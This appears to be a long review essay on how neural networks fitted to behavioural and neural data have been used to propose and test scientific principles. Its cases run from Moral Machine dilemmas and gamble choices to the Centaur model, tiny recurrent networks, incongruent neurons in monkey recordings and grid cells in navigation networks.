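The total gain is only 1.2 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction in every 83 decisions, because the starting model already predicted most dilemmas well. A standard automatic method did worse, with an accuracy of 75.8 per cent. It started from 1,562 features, including every two-way and three-way combination of the inputs, and kept 181 after discarding those that seemed not to matter. It could not find the contrasts because each depends jointly on which of twenty kinds of character are on each side.

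The researchers also gave the six contrasts to the network as extra inputs. This helped when there was little data but made almost no difference when there was a lot, which suggests that the original network had already learned something equivalent. The evidence concerns only the network's output, so it does not show that any unit in the network stands for "old against young".

The individual weights in the final model are hard to interpret. The weights for a man (0.339) and a dog (0.333) are nearly equal because a separate human-against-animal principle, with a weight of 1.034, accounts for most of the difference in how players valued them. In the model from the automatic method, which has no such principle, the weights are 0.692 for a man and 0.152 for a dog. Some of the added terms also duplicate each other. In a choice between people and animals, the car must be heading for one or the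 other, so the weight on a general preference for people can be shifted to the two more specific terms without changing any prediction. The final model has a little over 200 weights, and the data do not determine all of them separately.

### Three new experiments

An ad hoc principle is a rule that someone adds to a model to remove a misfit, without independent support at the time. After the researchers added a rule favouring people over animals, the model made wrong predictions for dilemmas between a criminal and an animal, so they added an ad hoc exception for criminals. To test whether this and two other patterns were real, they registered their predictions in advance and recruited 2,086 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person answered 28 dilemmas, and 14 of these tested the predictions. Five more checked that people were paying attention by asking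 them to choose between saving everyone and killing everyone.

In the first experiment, people chose between saving a dog and saving one of four men: a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary adult man. Each version of the dilemma received 326 answers. When the car was heading for a man who was crossing legally, 89 per cent of people saved the ordinary man over the dog, but only 65 per cent saved the criminal. Across all 18 comparisons, people saved the criminal 9 to 24 percentage points less often than the man he was compared with, and every difference was statistically significant.

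Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as dehumanization, meaning that players did not protect criminals over animals as they usually protect other people. But the model already had a separate weight for criminals, and a low enough weight would produce the same result without an added principle. The argument for the principle is that the weight alone did not accurately predict the original Moral Machine data. The new experiment confirmed the effect but didn't test the two explanations against each other.

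The second experiment concerned what the researchers call the age of responsibility. People chose between a child and an old adult, or between the same two with another adult added to each side. In a model that adds up weights, putting the same adult on both sides changes nothing. In the Moral Machine data, the added adults did affect choices if the child was crossing illegally. With the car heading for the young side, players saved a boy over an old man 64 per cent of the time, but when each had a man with him, the figure fell to 52 per cent. Players seemed to excuse a child for breaking the law, but not when the child was with an adult.

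Each version received 489 answers. The researchers expected a difference in the four comparisons with illegal crossing and none in the other eight. Three of the four expected differences were significant, and seven of the other eight comparisons showed no significant difference. The text presents this as confirmation, but the supplementary table, as printed, shows the opposite of the predicted direction, with people saving the boy 71 per cent of the time when a man is beside him and 64 per cent when he is alone. The column headings may be reversed. If they are correct, the result contradicts the hypothesis, and the statistical test would not have revealed this because it checks only whether two percentages differ.

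In the third experiment people chose between a man and a woman, or between a large person and an athlete. Moral Machine players tended to favour the woman and the athlete. When there was no crossing signal, players treated a woman or an athlete in the car's path as about halfway between a legal and an illegal crosser, but treated a man or a large person almost like an illegal crosser. The same pattern appeared in the experiment. With no signal, people saved an adult man in the car's path 14 per cent of the time, compared with a midpoint of 25 per cent between the rates for legal and illegal crossing. They saved an adult woman 55 per cent of the time, compared with a midpoint of 50 per cent. All four expected differences were significant and the four other comparisons were not, although with 326 answers a gap of 5 points is too small to detect reliably.

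These count as new predictions because the researchers committed to them beforehand and tested them on new people. The results show that the first and third patterns, and probably the second, are not artifacts of who visited the Moral Machine or of its damaged records. Most of the 200 or so weights have not been tested this way.

The experiments reveal much less about what happens in people's minds. Agrawal and his colleagues explain the age effect by the legal idea that children often don't know they are doing wrong. For the third effect they suggest motivated reasoning, in which players interpret the missing signal in a way that lets them save the character they favour. But the researchers did not ask players whom they blamed, or vary what the child knew. Even the broad contrasts could arise without players holding any principle about age or sex. Many dilemmas in the game differ in only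 one obvious respect, and players may give extra weight to whatever stands out. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, the experiments support the principles as intervening variables, but not yet as hypothetical constructs about how people reason.

### Networks that learned to predict gambles

Economists and psychologists have studied choices between gambles for much longer than choices about self-driving cars, and they have many more theories to compare. The simplest is that people choose the gamble with the higher expected value, the sum of each payoff times its probability. Expected utility theory replaces each payoff x with a subjective value u(x). Prospect theory also replaces each probability p with a subjective weight π(p), so that a gamble is worth

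V = Σ u(xᵢ)π(pᵢ)

The data set choices13k made it possible to test such theories on a large scale. According to *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), it contains people's choices on 13,006 pairs of gambles, collected on Mechanical Turk, with an average of 16 people per pair. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) analysed 9,831 of the pairs. They had neural networks learn the best curves for u and π, rather than choosing formulas by hand, and loosened the constraints one at a time. The model agreed with the majority of people on 81.4 per cent of pairs with u free, and on 82.3 per cent with π free as well. A network with no constraints, which received both gambles at once, reached 84.8 per cent. This improvement suggests that how much people value one gamble depends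 on what the other one offers.

The unconstrained network predicted well but was hard to interpret, so Peterson and his colleagues, who included Agrawal, did much as Agrawal's team had done. They compared the network with the older theories to find the kinds of problem on which the older theories did worst. The two that stood out were pairs in which a likely loss competes with high uncertainty, and pairs with a dominated gamble, which is plainly worse than the alternative. The researchers then built a new model with two versions of u and two of π. One version of u treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives losses more weight. One version of π leaves probabilities as they are, and the other exaggerates small ones. Two small networks set how the versions are mixed for each pair of gambles. For pairs with a dominated gamble, the model instead uses a single learned number, the probability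 that people choose the worse gamble.

This model agreed with the majority on 84.2 per cent of pairs, nearly as many as the unconstrained network. The main findings also held for 1,000 new pairs and a new group of people. But the learned number for dominated gambles is an opaque component, because nothing in the model explains why people would choose the worse gamble. They might have misunderstood the problem, found it confusing, or clicked without paying attention.

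### Laboratory and online choices

Another group later examined this possibility with a transfer test, in which a model learns from one data set and then predicts another. They compared choices13k with CPC15, a smaller set in which 446 people at two Israeli universities chose between the gambles in 150 pairs in a laboratory. A network that had learned how people choose in general should predict both sets well.

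A network that the researchers had tuned to the laboratory data had a mean squared error of 0.0053 on new laboratory problems, a typical miss of about 7 percentage points. On the online data its error was 0.0277, a typical miss of about 17 points. Networks trained on the online data also did worse on the laboratory data than on new online problems. The first drop in accuracy might only mean that 150 problems are too few to train on, but the second is harder to explain that way, since the online set is far larger and covers a much wider range of gambles.

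The researchers then looked for features of the gambles that predicted where the two kinds of network disagreed. The payoffs and probabilities on their own explained almost none of the disagreement. It depended instead on how clearly one gamble was better than the other. One measure of this is stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if, for any amount, it is at least as likely to pay that amount or more, and for some amounts it is more likely. In the laboratory, for 95 per cent of such pairs, people chose the better gamble between 84 and 100 per cent of the time. Online, the range was 62 to 97 per cent. The networks had learned this difference, and those trained on online choices made no extreme predictions.

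Inattention would have this effect, because random choices pull every percentage towards 50. To test the idea, the researchers took the laboratory network's predictions and added noise in two ways. They assumed that a fraction q of people guess, and for everyone else they multiplied the log odds of each prediction by a factor k below 1, which brings it closer to even. If p is the laboratory prediction, the prediction for online participants is

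P = q/2 + (1 − q)·s, where log(s/(1 − s)) = k · log(p/(1 − p))

The best fit had q = 0.28 and k = 0.62. With those values, if 95 per cent of laboratory participants would choose a gamble, only 76 per cent of online participants would, compared with a drop from 60 to 55 per cent for a less popular gamble.

These two numbers reduced the error on the online training data from 0.0269 to 0.0149, which closed more than half of the gap between the laboratory network and the networks trained on online data. The error on new online problems also fell, and, as expected, predictions of the laboratory choices got worse.

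The test supports noisier choices as the explanation for much of the difference, though part of it remained unexplained. The test does not identify who was guessing, because the overall percentages would be the same if 28 per cent of people always guessed or if everyone guessed 28 per cent of the time. The two groups also differed in ways other than care. The online participants were American workers who had a base payment of 75 cents and two blocks of trials for each pair, while the laboratory participants were Israeli students who had a larger base payment and five blocks.

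Even so, the learned number for dominated gambles now seems much less likely to show how people value risk. It at least partly measures how carefully online participants answered. The number correctly describes the data set, just as the X-ray network's sensitivity to a hospital label correctly described its training images. The 1,000 new problems could not separate attitudes to risk from careless answering, because the researchers also recruited the participants for those problems online, through a different website.

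The result also exposes a weakness in scientific regret minimization. Comparing a simple model with a network filters out random errors in individual records, because the network can't learn them, but it doesn't filter out a distortion that follows a pattern across the whole data set, because the network learns that too. Agrawal and colleagues hoped that having a person choose the new features would keep out spurious ones. People did choose the feature for the gambles, and it seemed reasonable because dominance has a long history in economics. A second data set, collected in a different way, exposed the problem.

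### Centaur and its critics

Centaur applies the same approach to almost all of experimental psychology. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*) took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 psychological experiments. The transcripts contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The training left the original weights fixed and adjusted only newly added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

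The researchers tested Centaur on several kinds of new evidence. For people whose data it had not seen, it gave the choices they made a probability of about 64 per cent (a geometric mean), compared with 57 for psychologists' own specialized models and 56 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur did better than the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also did better when a task's story changed. One well-known task sends players to planets in spaceships, and Centaur still predicted their choices when the task used magic carpets instead. On a task with three options, where similar tasks in its training had two, it gave people's choices a probability of about 66 per cent, compared with 38 for the specialized model. It also improved on Llama in a test of logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had left out of its training.

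These tests are stricter than checking the fit to the training data, but they test the whole model. Binz and his colleagues did not identify and test any particular thing that Centaur had learned. They also report that patterns of activity inside Centaur match human brain activity more closely after the extra training, and they included a network with random weights as a control. This comparison is between whole layers and brain scans, so it can't show that any one part of Centaur has a counterpart in the brain.

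*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to inferring mechanism from behaviour. It describes Binz and his colleagues as treating Centaur's ability to reproduce human choices as a sign that the model and the human mind work in similar ways. Their original claim is a little more careful, since it presents a model that predicts behaviour across many domains as a first step towards a unified theory of cognition. But the criticism is right that accurate prediction alone, however extensive, would not establish a shared mechanism. The psychologist Christopher Green had already raised a related objection to neural networks as theories of mind, that their units have no agreed interpretation.

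Centaur may be more useful for finding principles than as a theory. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) uses Centaur as the Moral Machine study used its neural network, and automates much of the search for what a simpler model has missed. The paper concedes that highly predictive models "offer limited insight into the underlying cognitive mechanisms". Any principles this search finds will need to be tested in new experiments, as the rule about criminals was, especially if no person has examined each one.

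New data may make stricter tests possible. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes 261,551 decisions by 591 people who took part in several tasks, including learning from feedback and choosing between gambles. Researchers can use such data to check whether a quirk that a model learned about someone in one task also appears in that person's choices in another. If it doesn't, the quirk probably reflects the task rather than the person.

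### Networks small enough to read

Centaur has tens of billions of weights. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) fits much smaller networks, of one to four units, to the choices of individual animals. A recurrent network carries its units' values from one trial to the next, so the units act as a memory of earlier trials. With only one or two units, a researcher can graph how each possible outcome changes that memory.

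In one task, a monkey chooses between two options, one rewarded 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and the odds swap without warning. Two monkeys completed 15,500 trials. Psychologists usually model this kind of learning by giving each option a value that rises after a reward and falls towards zero after a failure. Ji-An and his colleagues compared the networks with more than 30 models of this and related kinds across the animal tasks. The networks predicted better than any classical model that tracked the same number of changing quantities.

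The graphs contained several patterns that nobody had put there. The strangest was what the researchers call "drift-to-the-other". When a choice failed to pay, the value of that option moved towards the value of the alternative instead of towards zero:

Q(chosen) → Q(chosen) + α[Q(other) − Q(chosen)]

Here Q is an option's value and α is a number between 0 and 1. To check that the rule was not just a quirk of the network, they added it to an ordinary learning model. The new model predicted better than versions in which values fade towards zero, and almost as well as the two-unit network.

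Another pattern appeared in a task in which each choice usually leads to one place and occasionally to another. When an animal was rewarded after a rare outcome, classical models predicted that its preference would shift towards one of the choices. In the networks, the preference instead moved towards neutral. The effect was present in several rats and mice, and in one analysis it was stronger in the animals that performed better (correlation 0.62). That makes it less likely to be a meaningless by-product of fitting, although the performance scores were calculated from the same choices that the networks were fitted to.

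The researchers also fitted networks to different parts of an animal's data and obtained consistent predictions. In another check, they simulated learners that followed a known classical rule and fitted networks to the simulated choices. The best networks predicted these choices as well as the true rule did and no better, so the networks' extra flexibility did not seem to produce structure that wasn't there.

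The evidence from people is less direct. Each person had completed only 150 to 200 trials, too few to fit even a tiny network well, so the researchers trained a large network on everyone's data and then trained a small one for each person to imitate it. They found more odd patterns, such as rewards that sometimes lowered the value of options the person had not chosen. A pattern in one person's small network may partly come from other people's data. Still, adding these patterns to classical models improved the models' predictions.

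All of these checks used choices that other groups had already recorded and published. Testing the models on trials held back from fitting guards against chance patterns, but those trials come from the same animals in the same task. A new experiment could test drift-to-the-other more sharply. Suppose a monkey values one option at 0.8 and another at 0.4, and the experimenter stops rewarding the first. If the first option's value falls towards zero, it will drop below 0.4 and the monkey will come to prefer the second. If it instead drifts towards the second option's value, it will stop at 0.4 and the monkey will have no preference. Ji-An and his colleagues did not test this prediction on new animals.

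## Simulated neurons that predicted errors, and the search for them in monkey recordings

Ji-An and his colleagues could check the odd patterns in their networks only against more of the animals' choices. Pathak, Brincat and colleagues (2025) were able to check one in their own model against recordings of neurons. *Biomimetic model of corticostriatal micro-assemblies discovers a neural code* describes a simulation of part of the brain that learns to sort patterns of dots. Unexpectedly, about a fifth of its neurons signalled the wrong answer, and their signal grew stronger as the model learned. The researchers then found what looked like the same signal in recordings that members of the team had made from monkeys more than a decade earlier.

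### The monkeys' task and the simulated circuit

In the original experiment, Antzoulatos and Miller (*Differences between Neural Activity in Prefrontal Cortex and Striatum during Learning*, 2011) trained two macaques to sort patterns of seven dots into two categories. They made each pattern by shifting every dot of a hidden prototype in a random direction, so no simple rule separated the categories. Each pattern appeared for 0.6 seconds. After a one-second delay, the monkey looked left for one category or right for the other, and received a reward if it was correct.

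The monkeys had to learn new categories every day. They started with one pattern from each category, which they could memorize, and the number of patterns doubled at every stage until there were 256. They completed all eight stages in 19 of 24 sessions. Once they had learned the categories, they typically got 94 per cent of new patterns right at first sight. During the task, electrodes recorded 344 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and 256 in the striatum, a deeper structure that helps to select actions and learn from rewards.

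According to MIT's Picower Institute, where Earl Miller works, the simulation has four regions: a cortex, a striatum, a brainstem and a group of "tonically active" neurons. This last group releases bursts of the chemical acetylcholine, which add noise to the model's choices and make it try different answers. As the model learns, the cortex and striatum suppress this group more strongly, and the choices become more consistent.

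*Biomimetic Model of Corticostriatal Micro-assemblies*, a tutorial from Neuroblox, the project behind the model, builds the cortex from small circuits of Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. Each circuit connects five excitatory neurons, which make other cells more likely to fire, to one inhibitory neuron, which makes them less likely to fire. The most active excitatory neurons drive the inhibitory neuron, which then suppresses the others. Ten of these circuits, sparsely and randomly connected, make up a patch of cortex.

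A second tutorial, Neuroblox's *Synaptic Plasticity and Reinforcement Learning*, shows how a simplified version of the model makes a choice. The model's striatum has two blocks of neurons, one for each direction, and the more active block determines the choice. The strength of each connection from cortex to striatum then changes depending on how active the two connected cells were and on a simulated dopamine signal.

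### What the researchers built in

The researchers did not fit the model to neural recordings. The model learned the task by trial and error, as the monkeys had, and the researchers compared its activity with the animals' only afterwards. It improved at about the same uneven pace as the monkeys, and it reproduced a change in brain rhythms that Antzoulatos and Miller (2014), in *Increases in Functional Connectivity between Prefrontal Cortex and Striatum during Category Learning*, had found in the same animals. As the monkeys began to learn the categories, rhythms of 12 to 30 cycles per second in the prefrontal cortex and striatum became about 30 per cent more closely aligned with each other just before each choice. Alignment within each region changed by less than 5 per cent.

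In the model, closer alignment was associated with correct answers. The Picower Institute reports the same for the monkeys. In the 2014 results, however, alignment was stronger before errors than before correct answers while the monkeys were still memorizing single patterns.

The model partly depended on what neuroscientists already knew. Anand Pathak, who created it, and his colleagues repeatedly revised the design to obey constraints seen in real brains, including how rhythms synchronize neurons. Hodžić writes in *Computational model discovers new types of neurons hidden in decade-old dataset* that the model's waves emerged from its circuitry and were not added by design. But in the first tutorial, the brainstem component is set to impose a rhythm of 16 cycles per second on the cortex, the same frequency at which this rhythm was strongest in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. The rhythm's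 presence in the tutorial version is therefore no evidence for the model, although the settings do not obviously force alignment between regions to increase with learning.

The error-predicting neurons are better evidence because the researchers could not have adjusted the design to match cells they did not know the monkeys had.

### From the model to the recordings

When these neurons influenced the simulated circuit, the model tended to choose the wrong category. Learning should normally weaken such an influence, but the influence grew. Richard Granger of Dartmouth College, the senior author, recalls that the team first took the neurons for a quirk of the model. The team then searched the monkey recordings, sure that someone would already have mentioned such cells if they were there, and found them. They named the cells incongruent neurons.

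The original analysis was not designed to find them. In 2011 Antzoulatos and Miller measured how well each neuron distinguished the two categories by the absolute difference in its firing rate, which is the same whether the neuron favours the correct direction or the wrong one. They also used only correct trials for most of their analyses.

They did examine errors from the first two stages, and that result fits less well with the new claim. Early in trials with correct answers, the striatal neurons as a group carried information about the coming eye movement, with an average score of 1.90. Before an error, the score was only 0.02. The measure ignores which direction a neuron signals, so the score should have been higher if many striatal neurons had been strongly signalling the wrong direction at that point. A small minority of such neurons could still be lost in the average, and incongruent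 neurons may become important only later in learning.

Later errors are hard to study because they are rare. The 2011 analysis used 16 trials with new patterns from each stage, which at 94 per cent correct would include about one error. For this reason, the 2014 study left the final stage out of its comparison of errors and correct answers. Showing that the cells still predict errors after learning requires combining errors from many sessions.

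The 20 per cent figure applies to the model. Neither the Picower Institute nor Hodžić gives a figure for the monkeys, or says how many matching cells chance alone would produce. Without that comparison, it is hard to interpret finding some matching cells, because a large and varied population of neurons will always contain some that seem to match.

### How many would turn up by chance?

Suppose researchers record 600 neurons, as in 2011, and none of them is related to errors. A test with the usual 5 per cent threshold will still pick out about 30, and about half of these will fire more before errors. If the researchers test three separate parts of each trial and count any neuron that passes at least once, they will count about 86.

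Real neurons can produce many more false positives because their firing rates drift. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, showed this for a different claim, that some neurons in the striatum track how much reward an animal expects from a particular action. They simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates wandered at random, then paired them with choices from an unrelated learning task. A standard test classified 42 per cent of the neurons as value neurons, when slightly under 10 per cent were expected. Drifting firing rates change slowly, as does the value of an action while an animal learns, so the two often rise or fall together by chance. With a stricter test, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein could not detect value neurons even in real recordings where earlier work had identified them.

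Monkeys make more errors at the start of learning, so a neuron whose firing happens to decline during the session will seem to predict errors. Such drift can also make a neuron's preference for one category appear to strengthen.

A signal can survive stricter tests. In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalysed recordings from rats with four such tests. One compares each neuron's activity with the animals' behaviour in other sessions, where there can be no real connection. Another keeps the neuron's slow and fast fluctuations but scrambles their timing. On simulated neurons with no connection to value, all four tests gave about 5 per cent false positives. On the real recordings, they found fewer value neurons than the conventional test, but still more than expected by chance in most of the brain regions. Researchers could test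 incongruent neurons in the same way, by checking whether a neuron predicts the errors in its own session better than those in other sessions.

### Ordinary neurons before a wrong choice

A neuron can also predict errors because it signals where the monkey is about to look. Suppose a neuron fires 10 times a second before a look to the left and 4 times a second before a look to the right, whatever the pattern. The monkey sees 100 patterns from each category and makes 20 errors. Because it tends to look left when unsure, 15 of these errors are looks to the left. The neuron then averages 8.5 spikes a second before errors and 7.2 before correct answers. It seems to predict errors only because it fires more before looks to the left, which are more common among errors than among correct answers.

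A simulated network in *Learning to select actions shapes recurrent dynamics in the corticostriatal system* behaved similarly. Before a wrong choice, its activity moved closer to the pattern it would have had if the other choice had been correct. Other researchers had seen the same effect in closely related recordings of real neurons. Any circuit whose activity determines its choices should have some activity that favors the wrong choice before an error, even without a special class of neurons.

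Researchers can separate the two possibilities by comparing what a neuron responds to with what its activity predicts. An ordinary neuron for looking left fires more, on average, for patterns in the left-hand category, because the monkey usually answers correctly. It also fires more before mistaken looks to the left. An incongruent neuron should have conflicting preferences. It might fire more for patterns in the right-hand category, yet the monkey would be more likely to look left by mistake on the trials when the neuron fires most.

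Even a true conflict might have a simple cause. The dots move at random, so some patterns from one category resemble the other. For example, a neuron might respond to a dot in the upper corner, which is more common in the right-hand category. Rewards will strengthen its connection to the "look right" block, because looking right is usually correct when the neuron responds. The same connection will push the model toward the wrong answer whenever a left-hand pattern has a dot in that corner. This could explain why an influence that causes errors still grows with learning, but it applies to neurons that favour the wrong answer only occasionally. Neurons that consistently favour the wrong answer would need another explanation.

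### A reserve of alternatives?

Miller suggests that incongruent neurons keep other options available in case the rules change. If the left-hand category suddenly required a look to the right, a brain that still had some neurons favouring that answer might adapt faster. He presents this as a working explanation and says it needs more research.

The dot task cannot test the idea, because each category kept the same direction throughout a session. But Antzoulatos and Miller mention an earlier experiment by Anitha Pasupathy and Miller, who recorded from the same two regions while monkeys learned which way to look for each picture and then had to reverse what they had learned. If the hypothesis is right, neurons that favoured the wrong answer before a reversal should help to produce the correct one afterwards. Those recordings would also be a second data set in which to look for the cells. A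 neuron is incongruent only relative to the current rule, so its label would change at the reversal even if its response did not. Calling these cells a new type of neuron therefore goes beyond the evidence.

By early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique. The team that built the model includes the people who made the recordings. Several members also have a commercial interest in the model. Miller, Granger and others on the team founded Neuroblox.ai to develop such models for uses including drug testing, and their co-author Lilianne Mujica-Parodi is the company's chief executive.

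Researchers could run some tests without animals. They could silence the model's incongruent neurons to see whether it makes fewer errors, then rebuild it with different random connections and settings to see whether about a fifth of its neurons are always incongruent. The tutorial's simplified version stops learning if its noise or learning rates change too much, though Neuroblox warns that this version does not simulate physiology faithfully. The full model may tolerate such changes better, but rebuilding it is still a useful test because, in networks trained to navigate, whether brain-like units appear has depended on design choices.

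To show that incongruent neurons cause errors in animals, researchers would have to change the activity of those cells specifically. In *Information formatting in neuronal populations predicts differential functional contributions to behavior*, Ruff, Markman and colleagues (2026) stimulated a visual area and part of the prefrontal cortex in monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots, and found that stimulating each area changed the monkeys' choices in a different way. But stimulating a whole region would probably affect incongruent neurons and their neighbours together.

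A better experiment would first identify the incongruent neurons during the dot task, then silence only those, perhaps by making them sensitive to light. If these neurons cause errors, silencing them should reduce errors while the rule stays the same. If they also keep alternatives available, the animal should take longer to adapt when the experimenter swaps the two directions. If errors fall but adaptation doesn't slow, that would suggest the cells are only a source of mistakes. If silencing them changes neither, they probably accompany errors without causing them.

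## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

Pathak and colleagues noticed incongruent neurons in their model before anyone had reported them in monkeys. Grid cells, by contrast, were described in the brain in 2005, before two groups reported in 2018 that artificial networks trained to navigate develop similar units. This seemed to explain why the brain has grid cells, but a later study of more than 11,000 networks traced the units mainly to a choice the modellers had made about the networks' output.

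### Grid cells and path integration

As an animal moves around, a grid cell fires at many places that form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. The lattice does not depend on the animal's speed or direction. Grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus, where place cells are. A place cell fires at one or several locations, with no regular pattern. May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and John O'Keefe shared the 2014 Nobel Prize for discovering the two kinds of cell.

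Grid cells form groups called modules. The cells in a module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation but different positions. The spacing grows by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5 from one module to the next. A single module cannot distinguish two places exactly one lattice step apart, but a second module with a different spacing can.

Path integration means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. An animal that walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north in the dark can work out that its starting point is 5 metres away. Theorists had already built models in which grid cells do this. In these models, each neuron on a flat sheet excites its near neighbours and inhibits those farther away, so activity settles into evenly spaced bumps. Velocity signals then move the bumps along the sheet. The models correctly predicted that pairs of grid cells keep the same relationship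 when the animal changes environment. But the modellers had tuned the connections to produce the hexagonal pattern. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) point out in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that such models therefore can't show that the pattern is the best solution to any problem.

### Units that appeared in training

Trained networks seemed to avoid this difficulty. A simulated animal wanders around a square arena, and at each step the network receives the animal's velocity and estimates its position. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The researchers then map each hidden unit's average activity across the arena and calculate a grid score, which is high if the map looks the same when rotated by 60 degrees, as a triangular lattice does.

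*Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (Cueva and Wei, 2018) reported grid-like patterns in networks trained to navigate. The same year, Andrea Banino and co-workers wrote in Nature that such patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Edvard Moser, who was not involved in the work, found the result "striking" because the model came from a totally different perspective, according to The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain*.

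Neither result matched the brain closely. Cueva and Wei's lattices were square. Sorscher and colleagues found that the grid scores of the units in Banino's network were no higher than those of smoothed random noise. The network also failed outside its training arena. Once the simulated animal passed where a wall had been, the units' activity usually stopped changing.

Sorscher's team obtained much better lattices, which they first described in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019). They kept the activity of hidden units from falling below zero, since a biological neuron can't fire a negative number of times, and many units then developed regular hexagonal maps. In a later version, they wrote that such grids "arise generically in biologically plausible neural networks trained to path integrate".

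Evolution and artificial training are very different processes, so if both produce the same unusual pattern when faced with the same task, the task probably explains the pattern. This inference holds only if the task itself produced the pattern in the networks.

### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this by training more than 11,000 networks with different modelling choices. They used four network designs, four functions for the units' responses and three training algorithms. They also varied the random starting weights, the penalty on large weights and the rate of dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Most importantly, they varied the target, which is the form in which the network must output its position.

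The simplest target is a pair of coordinates. Another is a large set of outputs, each of which should be most active when the animal is at that output's preferred place in the arena. Modellers often call these outputs place cells. In a Gaussian target, each output's activity falls with distance from its preferred place, following a bell curve. In a centre-surround target, the modeller subtracts a broader bell curve from a narrower one, so the output is active near its preferred place and suppressed in a ring around it.

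Schaeffer and his colleagues counted a network as successful if its error was under 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres wide, and as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit had a grid score above 0.8. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before. Most networks learned the task, but fewer than 10 per cent of these had possible grid-like units, according to Schaeffer's summary of the study.

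| Target | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Coordinates (east–west and north–south) | None |
| Polar coordinates | None |
| Gaussian | None |
| Centre-surround, two curves of equal height | None |
| Centre-surround, heights adjusted to the best range | 1 run in 1,086 matched the next row |
| Centre-surround, "difference of softmaxes" | Often, at suitable widths |

The 10 per cent figure depends on how many networks of each kind the researchers trained, so it is not a property of path integration. A sweep with more networks of the last kind would have given a higher figure. The comparison between targets is more informative, because networks could learn the same task with any of them.

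For the last row, Schaeffer and colleagues also report that the papers from Sorscher's group described a difference between two curves of equal height, but their code used a difference of softmaxes. A softmax here divides each output's curve by the total of all the outputs' curves at that place. The code applied it separately to the narrow and broad curves, then subtracted one result from the other. When Schaeffer's team used the version described in the papers, the grids did not appear.

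### How the target produces the lattice

An earlier theory by Sorscher and his colleagues explains most of this. The hidden units must produce the target through a single layer of weights, so the most useful maps for them to learn are those that capture the most variation in the target across the arena.

If all the outputs have the same shape and cover the arena evenly, those maps are waves, meaning parallel stripes of high and low activity. The usefulness of a wave depends on the spacing of its stripes. Let r be the distance from an output's preferred place, and write the centre-surround target as

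T(r) = a·e^(−r²/2σ²) − b·e^(−r²/2τ²)

where σ is the width of the narrow curve, τ the width of the broad one, and a and b are their heights. For waves of spatial frequency k, which is 2π divided by the distance between stripes, the usefulness is proportional to

P(k) = [aσ²·e^(−σ²k²/2) − bτ²·e^(−τ²k²/2)]²

A Gaussian target has only the first term in the brackets. P is then largest at k = 0, which corresponds to a flat map with no stripes at all. Subtracting the broad curve can cancel this flat part. The cancellation is complete when aσ² = bτ², so that the two curves enclose the same volume, and the softmax step brings about roughly this balance. P is then zero at k = 0 and reaches its peak at

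k² = 2·ln(τ²/σ²) / (τ² − σ²)

If the broad curve is twice as wide as the narrow one, the best stripes are about 6.5σ apart. If the two curves have equal heights instead, the flat map has about 100 times the power of the best of these closely spaced waves, so such a target doesn't favour a lattice.

The preferred spacing doesn't determine the direction of the stripes, because waves with the same spacing are equally useful whichever way they run. On a graph of frequencies, these waves form a ring. A network without further constraints can mix them in any proportions, which gives irregular patterns. But in a small arena with a broad target, the only suitable waves run parallel to the walls, and combining those gives a square lattice like Cueva and Wei's.

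Preventing units from having negative activity favours hexagonal patterns. When three striped waves of amplitude 1 are set at 60 degrees to one another with their crests meeting, the peaks of their sum form a triangular lattice. The sum rises to 3 at those peaks but never falls below −1.5, whereas the sum of two such waves at right angles ranges from −2 to 2. Because the three-wave pattern has shallower troughs relative to its peaks, a unit that can't go below zero can reproduce it with less distortion.

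This derivation does not involve movement. Sorscher and colleagues trained three kinds of network, including one that received no velocity signal and did no path integration. All three developed hexagonal grids when they had centre-surround targets and were restricted to non-negative values. Schaeffer's networks with other targets tracked position accurately without forming grids. In these models, then, path integration is neither necessary nor sufficient for grid units.

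The derivation also accounts for the spacing of the lattice, which grows in proportion to σ. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this in trained networks and found that almost every network had only one characteristic spacing, whereas a brain has several modules with different spacings. When they varied σ to imitate a series of modules, the ratios between neighbouring spacings were closer to 1 than to the roughly 1.4 that biologists observe. Because the modeller's choice of σ sets the spacing, the spacing cannot count as a prediction.

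Unlike these targets, biological place cells vary in the size of the area where they fire, and many fire in more than one area. Schaeffer's team took the settings that best produced grids and made the targets more realistic, giving each output four areas on average, with widths from 6 centimetres to a metre. The networks located the animal just as accurately, but the grid units disappeared.

### The reply from Sorscher's group

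Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that grid cells "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should" and not otherwise. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, because the kind of target and the ban on negative activity were already among its conditions for grid cells, and thousands of networks that lacked these conditions are no evidence against it. It is a weaker defence of the claim that grids arise generically from training on path integration.

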